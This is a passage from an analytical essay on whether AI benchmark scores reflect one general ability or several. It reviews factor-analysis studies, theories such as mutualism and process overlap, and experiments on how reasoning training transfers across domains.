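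The clearest separation in the study concerns instruction following. The benchmark for it, IFEval, checks whether a model obeys explicit requirements such as a word limit. The general factor rises steeply and reliably with a model's size, but the part of performance specific to IFEval has almost no relationship with size after controlling for other influences. That part is much higher in models that use a chat template, a marker of instruction tuning. Two measures that depend on different features of a model are better candidates for being distinct than two whose correlations differ slightly. The evidence is observational, though, and developers who tune their models for conversation may differ from other developers in many ways. Developers also train directly for instruction following, and it is not one of the six abilities.

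### Do benchmarks of paid work measure something different?

Zhu used the discriminant criterion to check whether his four "economic" benchmarks, which cover paid work and tool use, measure anything that the other eight do not. The four are GDPval, which compares models' output on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which models work at a command line; τ³-Banking, which has multi-step banking procedures; and τ²-Bench, which tests tool use. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and instruction following.

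Only 96 of the 548 configurations on the leaderboard had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and these made up his main sample. He set four hypotheses and their thresholds before analysing the data, and he reports that two of them failed.

One of the hypotheses that failed was that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor. They correlate with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other, so they nearly fail the discriminant criterion. Parallel analysis kept a single factor both before and after he adjusted the scores for release date.

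When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one. He is right to treat this result as exploratory, because the three factors were strongly correlated and the loadings were uncertain. The loading for τ²-Bench, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.78. AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, also had a loading of 0.69 on the supposed economic factor, which is higher than those of τ²-Bench (0.50) and τ³-Banking (0.54). If the factor does reflect a separate ability, "economic" may be the wrong name for it.

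Zhu then tested whether several factors would predict scores better than one. He hid one economic benchmark, such as GDPval, and divided the 96 configurations into five groups. Using four of the groups, he estimated three factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fitted a rule for predicting the hidden benchmark from those factors. He applied the rule to the fifth group and repeated the process until he had held out each group once. He compared the results with his predictions from the simple average of the eleven benchmarks, which captured 77% of the variation.

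The three factors did better, capturing 81% of the variation in economic scores. The typical error fell from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations, and squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero.

These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum of the inputs while penalising extreme weights. The three factors also predicted better than the simple average with elastic net, another linear method. The simple average did better with two methods built from decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits. Zhu prioritises the linear methods because they had smaller errors, which is sensible with only 96 configurations. But his plan had not specified a method, so the advantage of several factors is less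 secure than the interval suggests.

Finding one factor with the structural test is consistent with finding several with the predictive test, as the example with four tests shows. Suppose the correlations between vision and language are 0.7, and a researcher wants to predict a new vision test that correlates at 0.8 with the two existing vision tests and at 0.7 with the language tests. The average of the four existing tests explains 70.3% of the variation in the new one. Adding the difference between vision and language raises this to 72.8%. The difference improves the prediction even though Kaiser's rule would discard it as too small to count as a factor.

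Using three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by a slightly larger average amount, so the gain does not show that the economic benchmarks are special. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, he kept the other three as predictors. Some of the improvement could therefore come from similar benchmarks, since Terminal-Bench Hard was still available for predicting Terminal-Bench v2.1. He did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once. His results support reporting the twelve scores separately, but they give little reason to treat paid work as a separate ability.

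### Cognitive labels against random groups

Benchmark designers usually group tests by subject or format. Psychologists' groupings, which are based on decades of experiments with people, might suit models better. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 classic psychology experiments to text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The experiments fall into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition.

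If the groups correspond to abilities in the models, tasks from the same group should correlate more strongly than tasks from different groups. In the models, the average correlation was instead 0.021 lower within groups than between them, and the interval around that difference included zero. Hou and colleagues also had scores from 345 people on five of the tasks, and there the correlations were 0.158 higher within groups, as expected. The data was too uncertain to establish a real difference between the people and the models.

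Part of the problem is that tests meant to measure the same ability can disagree. Two working-memory tasks, repeating digits and spotting a letter that matches one shown two or three steps earlier, correlate at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in the models. Measurement error probably doesn't explain the low correlation, because the models' scores on both tasks were highly consistent. Most leaderboards have the opposite problem. Their tests correlate so strongly across all subjects that little variation is left for distinct abilities to explain.

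Hou and colleagues also tested whether the groups help predict scores. They left out one family of related models at a time and predicted its score on each task from a general component based on the other twelve families. Adding the family's results on other tasks from the same group reduced the prediction error by 3.02%, with an interval from −5.85% to 6.01%.

Hou and colleagues compared that figure with the results from all 600,600 ways of dividing 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. Of these groupings, 14.62% predicted at least as well as the psychologists' grouping, so the psychological labels showed no reliable advantage over random ones. They add that this does not prove the two kinds of labels are equivalent.

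A test can also miss real structure because it is too weak, so the study simulated models whose abilities were grouped about as strongly as in the human data. In 97 of 100 simulations, at most 5% of random groupings did as well as the true one, so the comparison with random groupings would probably have detected structure that strong. The interval around the gain was much less sensitive, excluding zero in only 26 of the same simulations.

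Grouping the tasks by response format instead of by psychological ability reduced the error by 4.63%. That figure is unreliable too, but it raises Campbell and Fiske's concern about method. Response format may affect a model's score as much as the ability the task is supposed to measure.

The adaptations and the choice of models limit what these results can show about the abilities themselves. In several of the memory experiments, the material stayed visible to the model, so it could copy a list that a person taking the original test would have had to remember. Hou and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, and only nine of their 54 models had 27 billion parameters or more. The safest conclusion is that a label that works for a human test may not apply to its text version. Larger models, or tests that really require memory, might show clearer groups.

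*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) uses predetermined categories more successfully. Its method, ADeLe, rates each question's demands on 18 scales fixed in advance and compares them with a model's levels to predict whether the model will answer that question correctly.

Suppose a model does well on difficult logic but poorly on questions about what other people believe. A prediction based on its overall score might give it the same 70% chance of success on every question. A method based on what each question demands could instead predict success on a logic puzzle and failure on a story about a misunderstanding, even if both came from the same benchmark.

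This does not contradict the results of Hou and colleagues. Their groups were supposed to explain why some models do better than others on particular tasks, whereas ADeLe's scales explain why a given model answers some questions correctly and not others. If every model's level on all 18 scales rose in lockstep with its size, the levels would correlate perfectly across models and fail the discriminant criterion. The scales would still be useful for prediction, because questions differ in what they require. Predicting success on individual questions is a good reason to use the scales, but it is not by itself evidence that they measure 18 separate abilities.

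### Has the general factor weakened?

Abilities that were hard to separate in older models may be easier to separate in newer ones. Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when most developers were building larger models in similar ways. He thinks it weakened as developers began to specialise and then to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He grouped models by release date and calculated the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

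| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall to 64%, the most striking figure, rests on only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on the same four benchmarks, which destroyed any real relationship between them, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. He acknowledges that he cannot statistically confirm a second factor in this period.

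The reported size of that second factor is also too large. Four standardised tests have a total variance of 4. The first factor accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves 1.44 for everything else, but Krakauer's table gives the second factor a variance of 1.88. His values for the other periods are too high by a multiplier that depends on the number of models, and the same correction reduces 1.88 to about 1.41.

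In a firmer comparison, which uses five benchmarks and seven models from each of the two middle periods, the first component's share falls from 92% to 77%. The reasoning models cannot have caused this decline because they arrived after it. Krakauer attributes it to developers pursuing different designs and training some models specifically for programming.

There are simpler explanations. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and correlations tend to fall when many models approach the maximum score, because the differences between them shrink. The samples are also small. The two shares correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.90 and 0.71, and seven models per period are too few to distinguish those values reliably for any single pair of benchmarks.

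In Zhu's more recent data, which includes reasoning models, the first component's share is still 79%, so the general factor is unlikely to have collapsed. Whether it has weakened somewhat can't be determined by comparing the two studies, because they used different tests and models.

Krakauer also argues for specialisation. He removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and examined the remaining correlations between the benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs between abilities beneath the general factor.

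The calculation would produce a negative average even if there were no trade-offs. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Someone who scores 90 and 80 on two exams is 5 points above their average on the first and 5 below it on the second, even if studying for the first didn't harm their result on the second.

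With five benchmarks, the remainders for each model must add up to zero, and so the variance of their sum is zero as well. If each remainder has variance v and the average covariance between two of them is m, then:

5v + 20m = 0, so m = −v/4

The 20 comes from counting each of the ten pairs of benchmarks twice. Dividing m by v gives an average correlation of −0.25. Purely random scores would give the same average, and Krakauer found −0.24. He also reports that four negative correlations persisted across two periods in his four-benchmark data, but by the same arithmetic the average correlation in those data must be about −0.33.

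A pair's correlation can still be informative if it is far from −0.25. After Krakauer removed the component, competition mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming had 0.53. These may be real groups, although the second component in this data was far too small to pass parallel analysis. School arithmetic and graduate-level science had the most negative correlation, at −0.80. But when Krakauer adjusted the original scores for release date without removing the general factor, the same pair had a correlation of 0.47, so models that were unusually good at one for their time also tended to be unusually good at the other.

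## Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even among models of about the same age. There are four main explanations. The scores may have a shared cause, such as network size. The tests may rely on some of the same processes. Growth in one ability may help other abilities grow, a hypothesis known as mutualism. Or developers may be paying for improvement on every task at once.

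More than one of these explanations can be true, but they have different consequences for a company that spends next year's whole training budget on programming. If programming shares processes with planning, or helps planning develop, the company's model should get better at both. If every ability needs its own investment, planning will not improve.

### A shared cause

The most obvious possible cause is scale, since larger networks usually do better on most text tests. Training data and network design may also contribute, since nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and use the same basic design, the transformer. Krakauer would consider the general factor closer to a real mechanism if the correlations come from the transformer or from training to predict text, and closer to a statistical summary if they come from shared text or from newer models being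 better at everything.

If scale alone produced the correlations, they would disappear among models of equal scale. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns tested this using parameter count, the usual measure of a network's size. He used 4,395 models and 19 text tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. He then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual scores and correlated the remainders across tasks.

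This is the adjustment mentioned earlier, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative, but most of the overall correlation remained.

A rough calculation also suggests that size alone does not explain the correlations between tasks. The curve explained 52% of the variation in scores on the task most closely tied to size and 12% on the task least tied to it. If size were the only thing two tasks had in common, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with size. No pair could then exceed about 0.52, but the average pair correlates at 0.64.

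Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is a stand-in for scale. In his standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. His preferred analysis adds parameter count and also assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score instead of a straight line. In that analysis, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. With the S-shape alone, they accounted for 41% and 37%. The S-shape therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding parameter count made almost no difference.

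The remaining correlation of 0.48 could still come from a shared cause. Two networks with seven billion parameters each may have been trained on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more will tend to do better on most tasks. All 19 tasks are also multiple choice, which may add to the correlation. Kearns says that his analysis cannot establish causes.

### Overlapping processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

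Suppose the score on each of two tests is the sum of 20 equally important processes, 11 of which are shared. The scores will correlate at 11/20, or 0.55. Such overlap can arise by chance. If every test draws a random 55% of all the available processes, then on average 55% of one test's processes will also be in another's, and the average correlation will again be about 0.55. In a language model, a shared process might be keeping track of which character "she" refers to, which would help with both summarising a novel and guessing what someone in it believes.

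The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to this theory. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, although they should need few processes. Some tests that look unrelated correlate more strongly than tests that look alike. And brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, although it should impair several if abilities share processes.

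A version of the second objection applies to AI scores. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores for history and health knowledge correlated far more strongly with each other than did scores on two sets of questions from the same mathematics exam. Thomson's defenders could answer that nobody knows which processes a network uses for these questions, so similar questions may need different processes. That is a fair answer, but it makes the theory very hard to refute.

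Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, make a similar complaint, that Thomson never said what the bonds were. In their alternative, process overlap theory, many tests use executive attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, while other processes are specific to a domain, such as verbal or spatial tasks. Burgoyne (2022) explains that tests with similar content cluster because they share both kinds of process. This would produce the pattern in Epoch AI's benchmarks, where correlations are high across categories but somewhat higher within them.

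The theory also limits how far one strength can make up for another weakness. In a simplified version of its formula, the chance of answering a question correctly is:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θg − bg)) × 1/(1 + e^−(θs − bs))

Here θg is a person's executive ability and θs is their ability in the domain, while bg and bs are how much of each the question requires. Someone whose abilities match these requirements has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of success. If their spatial ability became unlimited, their chance of answering a spatial question correctly would rise only to 0.5, because executive attention would still fail half the time.

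Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, 50 each for executive, reasoning, verbal and spatial ability. A typical verbal question drew on 14 verbal processes and 6 executive ones, while a reasoning question drew on 6 reasoning processes and 14 executive ones. The simulated people had no general ability, but a standard statistical model with a general factor at the top fitted the nine tests almost perfectly. They call this a proof of concept. It shows that overlap is enough to produce a general factor, but not that it does so in people, let alone in AI models.

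There is little direct evidence about AI. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) compares benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For each benchmark, the researchers looked for words in ordinary text whose perplexity predicts models' scores. By this measure, knowledge and reasoning benchmarks had much in common, while coding had the least in common with the others. They also found that question format influences the raw correlations between scores. Their method shows which benchmarks depend on similar exposure to text, but a model could learn two abilities from the same text without using the same processes for both.

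### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out independent and become correlated as they develop. They compare the mind to a lake, where clear water, more plants and more kinds of fish may occur together because each can help sustain the others, so an ecologist wouldn't look for a single "lake quality" behind all three. In one of their examples from psychology, short-term memory helps children develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient.

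They borrowed their equation from population biology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

The left side is the rate at which ability i grows, and xᵢ is its current level. Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help from other abilities, which in people depends on limits such as the capacity of the relevant brain systems. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and aᵢ sets the speed of growth. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches Kᵢ. The second adds the help from the other abilities.

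Growth stops when the right side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ then gives the final level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The speed aᵢ has dropped out, so a slow developer ends up at the same level as a fast one.

If planning and social cognition each have K = 1 and each helps the other with M = 0.3, both settle at 1.43, the solution of x = 1 + 0.3x. If K for planning then rises to 1.5 and nothing else changes, planning settles at 1.98 and social cognition at 1.59. Social cognition gains 0.16 from the change to planning. Raising its own K to 1.5 instead would have added 0.55, so in this example the indirect gain is 30% of the direct gain.

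This is enough to create a correlation. If the K values for the two abilities are independent and equally spread out across many systems, the final levels will correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.55 when M is 0.3. The final levels also rise steeply as M increases. With M = 0.9 both abilities settle at 10, and with M = 1 they never stop growing. The ecologist Robert May called this an "orgy of mutual benefaction", and van der Maas and colleagues exclude such values as unrealistic.

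A simulation of 1,000 people, each with 16 abilities, compared two cases. In one, the K values were independent and every ability helped every other with M = 0.05. In the other, no ability helped any other, but the K values were correlated at 0.5, as they would be if one underlying resource limited every ability. The test scores correlated at about 0.5 in both cases, and a single factor fitted both sets of scores well.

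Abilities don't have to help each other equally, and some can even hinder others. The positive manifold still appeared when about a fifth of the links were harmful. Dividing the abilities into four groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups, produced four group factors as well as a general one. Mutualism can therefore account for abilities that are correlated but still distinguishable.

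If abilities help one another develop, people can have high general scores for different reasons. One person may have started with an exceptional memory that helped everything else develop, and another with exceptional language. A researcher who looked for one thing that all high scorers have more of might find nothing.

### What grows in an AI system

A child's abilities develop together over years in one brain. For AI, "growth" could refer to a training run, a series of models or the whole field.

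Within a training run, the x values are the network's abilities at a given moment. M describes how much each ability helps the network learn the others, for example how much a better grasp of other people's goals helps it learn from planning examples. K is the level an ability could reach without that help, given the network's size and the training data for that ability. This is the closest match to the original theory, but developers often stop training when the budget runs out, before the abilities have levelled off. The formula for the final level is then only an approximation.

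Across a series of models, one ability can support another through a company's staff and finances. A model that is good at judging arguments can grade practice answers for the next model. Revenue from a model that sells well because of its programming ability can pay for mathematics training. Both are forms of mutual support, but the second is hard to tell apart from a developer paying for every ability separately.

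Progress in language at one company could speed up robotics at another, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, has used mutualism to model AI progress. This kind of help can make the best scores for several abilities rise over the same years. It doesn't explain why one model beats another released in the same month across many tests, because help equally available to all developers gives none of them an advantage. The correlations that remain after adjusting for release date must have some other source.

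### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the clearest statement of the idea that developers pay for everything at once. It describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only make that ability better or worse, so when a model improves, it improves at everything.

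In the "contingent" world, models can have many independent abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Because customers want models that can do many things, developers do all of that work, and the scores rise together even though improving one ability doesn't improve another.

AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, since they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks just by learning to predict text from the web. Their success also counts against the premise that improving each ability takes completely unrelated work. The premise about customers is much easier to accept, because most leading developers sell general-purpose models.

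Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on its own collection of benchmarks, which includes tests with images and video. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks Epoch AI lists and explained about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers, doing simulated office work and playing a factory-building game, and low if they were good at understanding video, visual physics puzzles and very hard mathematics.

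The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The post treats this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and on tasks where a model acts over many steps. It did not invest similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional there.

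Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found a similar profile. It compares each Claude model's general score with its separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations did better in software engineering than their general score would suggest, and worse in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, however, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

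The earlier post describes the second component as not very strong evidence, with good reason. Many models had not taken every test, so the analysis filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. If these were often other Claude models, the method would have made the Claude family look more alike than it is.

A lopsided profile is also weak evidence about whether one ability helped another. Claude's profile would look much the same whether its programming training improved its mathematics less than its programming or not at all. Either new spending by Anthropic on mathematics training or general improvements that reached mathematics late could explain why the gap is closing. The profile does rule out the strictest version of the deep world, in which developers cannot improve one ability more than another. But a large general ability with some specialisation on top would fit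 the data as well as the contingent world does.

The post mentions developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries as another possible sign. They would have less reason to spend this money if every skill came with general ability. Even this is inconclusive, because training on one industry's tasks might help with many others.

The author suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they have not seen in training. In the contingent world, nobody would have paid for skill at these tasks, so scores on them should have little to do with general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models fail also get more attention, which could make failures to generalise seem more common than they are.

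The answer matters for forecasts because, in the contingent world, AI could still improve at almost everything, but only while developers could afford each improvement.

### Why correlations cannot settle it

Each of the four explanations can produce exactly the same correlation. Here are four ways for planning and social cognition scores to correlate at 0.55:

| Explanation | What would give a correlation of 0.55 |
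|---|---|
| Shared cause | Both scores correlate at 0.74 with scale and have nothing else in common |
| Overlapping processes | Each test uses 20 independent processes, 11 of them the same |
| Mutualism | Independent K values, with each ability helping the other at M = 0.3 |
| Separate investment | Each score depends only on its own budget, and the two budgets correlate at 0.55 |

Testing more models would only measure the 0.55 correlation more precisely. Adding more tests would help a little, because some versions of an explanation produce distinctive patterns of correlations. According to van der Maas and colleagues, mutualism in which every ability helps every other equally is statistically equivalent to a single factor that affects every test equally. If each ability helps only its neighbours in a ring, no factor model is equivalent. Correlations can therefore rule out particular versions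 of an explanation, but another version will usually fit.

Adjusting for scale has the same limitation. Companies that can afford very large networks can also afford training data for every subject, so parameter count is partly a measure of budget. If a correlation falls after the adjustment, scale may have caused the correlation, or the adjustment may have removed some of the effect of investing in each subject separately.

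Watching abilities develop would be more informative. Developers save copies of a network at intervals during training. Anyone with access to these copies could check whether strong planning at one point predicts faster growth in social cognition afterwards, as mutualism implies. But a batch of good training data could also produce this pattern by improving planning first and social cognition later, without either ability helping the other.

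Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides what changes. Three of them together could separate the four explanations. One gives a model extra planning practice and compares it with a copy that gets the same amount of additional training on ordinary text. Another trains a larger network without any material meant to teach social cognition. The last takes a finished network and disables a part that it needs for planning. In each case the researcher measures social cognition:

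| Experiment | Shared cause (scale) | Overlapping processes | Mutualism | Separate investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra planning practice, same scale | No change | Improves | Improves | No change |
| Larger network, no social training | Improves | Improves | Improves | No change |
| Disabling part of a finished network | No change | Gets worse | No change | No change |

The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone applied. Overlap and mutualism differ only in the last row. Under overlap, planning and social cognition use the same process, so disabling it harms both immediately. Under mutualism, planning helps social cognition develop, but a finished network no longer needs that help, so disabling planning would harm social cognition only if it happened during training. In the example with M = 0.3, keeping planning at zero throughout training would leave social cognition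 at 1 instead of 1.43.

Each experiment needs a careful control. Ordinary text contains many stories about people, so researchers could reduce the social material in a training set but would find it nearly impossible to remove it all. Disabling part of a network can harm every ability by disrupting the network as a whole, so they would need to disable other parts of the same size for comparison. Training experiments of the first kind are the most common. In these, the size of the improvement matters as much as whether there is one. If an hour of planning practice improves social cognition a tenth as much as an hour of social practice would, the two abilities are connected, but a developer who wants both will still have to train both.

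## Transfer between reasoning, planning and learning

Transfer is the change in one ability that results from training on another. Researchers measure it by training a model on one class of tasks and testing it on others. Most of the recent experiments concern reasoning, the ability to solve problems that take several steps, such as mathematics problems and logic puzzles. These problems are easy to train on because software can check the answers. Planning relies heavily on reasoning, as does learning a rule from a few examples.

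### The transfer ratio

Suppose mathematics training raises a model's logic score by 2 points. That would be impressive if the same amount of logic training raised it by 3, and negligible if logic training raised it by 20. The transfer ratio compares the two gains:

transfer ratio from A to B = (gain on B from training on A) / (gain on B from the same amount of training on B)

If training on mathematics improves a model's logic score by 2 and training on logic improves it by 20, the ratio from mathematics to logic is 0.1. A ratio of 1 means that training on the first subject improves the second as much as training on the second directly. A ratio of 0 means that it has no effect on the second subject, and a negative ratio means that it makes the model worse at it.

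Unlike a correlation between mathematics and logic scores, a transfer ratio can differ by direction, even when the transferred gains are equal. If training in each domain raises scores in the other by 10 points, but logic training raises logic scores by 80 and mathematics training raises mathematics scores by only 20, the ratio is 0.125 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. The ratios can also differ because one domain requires the other. A model that practises physics problems also practises algebra, but algebra problems need no physics.

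The ratio is unreliable when training on B barely improves B, because small errors in the denominator then change it a lot.

### One base model, one domain, many tests

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran the standard experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy on each of four domains (mathematics, science, logic and a mixture of 36 kinds of puzzle), using 5,000 problems per domain. The logic problems were all "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some islanders always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. They then tested every copy on all four domains.

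They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most common method in these studies. The model writes a group of eight answers to each problem, and software marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

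The table gives the gains in percentage points, with the transfer ratios in brackets.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 (0.33) | +9.0 (0.12) | +3.8 (0.14) |
| Science | +20.8 (0.81) | +27.3 | +3.6 (0.05) | +2.3 (0.09) |
| Logic | +24.2 (0.94) | +13.4 (0.49) | +76.6 | +3.4 (0.13) |
| Puzzles | +18.2 (0.71) | +18.5 (0.68) | +12.8 (0.17) | +26.7 |

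Mathematics performance improved about as much from logic training as from mathematics training. Performance on logic and puzzles hardly improved without direct training. Science fell in between and, oddly, gained twice as much from puzzle training as from mathematics training.

These ratios are rough. The four copies should have started with nearly the same mathematics score, but their recorded starting scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, and the logic-trained copy had the lowest. Measured from the average starting score, the ratio from logic to mathematics is 0.79 instead of 0.94.

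The science column has a bigger problem, because all four copies started at around 10% on the test, GPQA. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The copies were probably failing to finish their answers or to give them in a form that the software could read. Mathematics training raised the score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, so the gain may not reflect any improvement in science.

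### The same pattern in other studies, with exceptions

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found much the same thing with six domains and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B (7 and 32 billion parameters). They trained on 3,000 problems from each domain. Both models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on another domain. To improve at logic, simulation (predicting a program's output) or questions about tables, they needed training in that same domain.

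Cheng and colleagues present most of these results as a heatmap, coloured from the lowest to the highest score on each test. This ranks the training domains but gives no transfer ratios. The detailed results also qualify the pattern, because within mathematics and code, mainly the easier tests benefited from training in other domains. AIME, a hard mathematics competition, gained considerably less.

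Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, also started from Qwen2.5-7B, but found that some domains harmed each other:

| Trained on | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Puzzle tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 (−0.50) | +13.4 (0.25) |
| Code | −3.3 (−0.13) | +6.5 | +13.5 (0.25) |
| Puzzles | +7.0 (0.28) | +3.9 (0.60) | +52.9 |

The training sets ranged from about 8,000 to 20,000 problems, so the ratios are only approximate. The ratios for code are especially unreliable because code training added only 6.5 points.

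In this table the ratio from puzzles to mathematics is 0.28, compared with 0.71 in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Most of the difference comes from the choice of test. Li and colleagues average three mathematics tests, including Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Their mathematics training included Countdown problems and raised that score by more than 50 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that both teams used, puzzle training added 11.2 points and mathematics training added 15.6, for a ratio of 0.72. The close match to 0.71 is partly luck, because mathematics training without the Countdown problems added 19.6 points, which would lower the ratio to 0.57.

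*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic results. It compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. Twelve got worse outside their training domains, but six of those also got worse inside them, so some of the decline is due to training that went badly.

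Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, with one domain per copy. The model had already been trained on a much stronger model's worked answers. No copy made a statistically significant gain on the other domains taken together. The mathematics copy improved at code but got worse at questions about law, medicine and finance. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions, so the transfer ratio for that domain has a negative denominator and is meaningless. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about knowledge is a "conceptual superset" of mathematical reasoning. A simpler reading is that mathematics improved here for the same reason that it improves after training on knights and knaves puzzles, whatever that reason is.

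Two further studies report broader gains. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 programs that generate fresh problems and check the answers, so a model cannot have memorised them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores by 29.1 points and geometry scores by 22.3, while training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8. They tested training within a category on different problems, so the gains across categories cannot be expressed as a share of the gains within one.

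Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (*GLYPHBENCH*, September 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text-based games, and its accuracy on 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. A copy trained on mathematics reached 62.3%, and one trained on code reached 59.0%.

The copy trained on games scored 1.19 points higher than the copy trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. That interval covers only the uncertainty from testing one trained copy of each kind, and a second training run could give a different result. The mathematics copy also trained on just 100 fixed problems, whereas the games produced new situations each time. Training on games seems to be about as useful for these problems as training on mathematics, which is surprising, but the experiment does not show that it is better.

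### Drawing out old skills or building new ones

Cheng et al. and Yang et al. both attribute the pattern to pretraining data. This data contains a great deal of mathematics, so the model already has the skill and almost any reinforcement learning will draw it out, but it contains few knights and knaves puzzles, so the model has to learn to solve them during reinforcement learning. The rival view is that training on any kind of reasoning builds a general ability to reason, which the model can use everywhere.

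On its own, the explanation that logic is rare in pretraining data risks being circular. Neither team measured how much logic the Qwen models' pretraining data contained. If the main evidence that logic is rare is that training on other domains doesn't improve performance on it, the explanation only restates the result.

A better test is whether the model could sometimes solve the problems before training. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, its chance of solving it within 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. Training that raises its success rate from 2% to 60% greatly raises its score on ordinary tests without enabling it to solve anything it couldn't solve before.

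Cheng and colleagues compared their models with the originals this way, after training on all six domains. On AIME, the trained 7B model did better with few attempts, but the original caught up at 64, which fits the idea that training draws out an existing skill. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver fills in a grid from clues such as who lives next door to whom, trained models of both sizes solved more than the originals even with many attempts. The trained 32B model also beat its original on AIME at every number of attempts, so mathematics training may give a larger model new skills. The results change with the randomness setting used to generate answers, and Cheng and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them.

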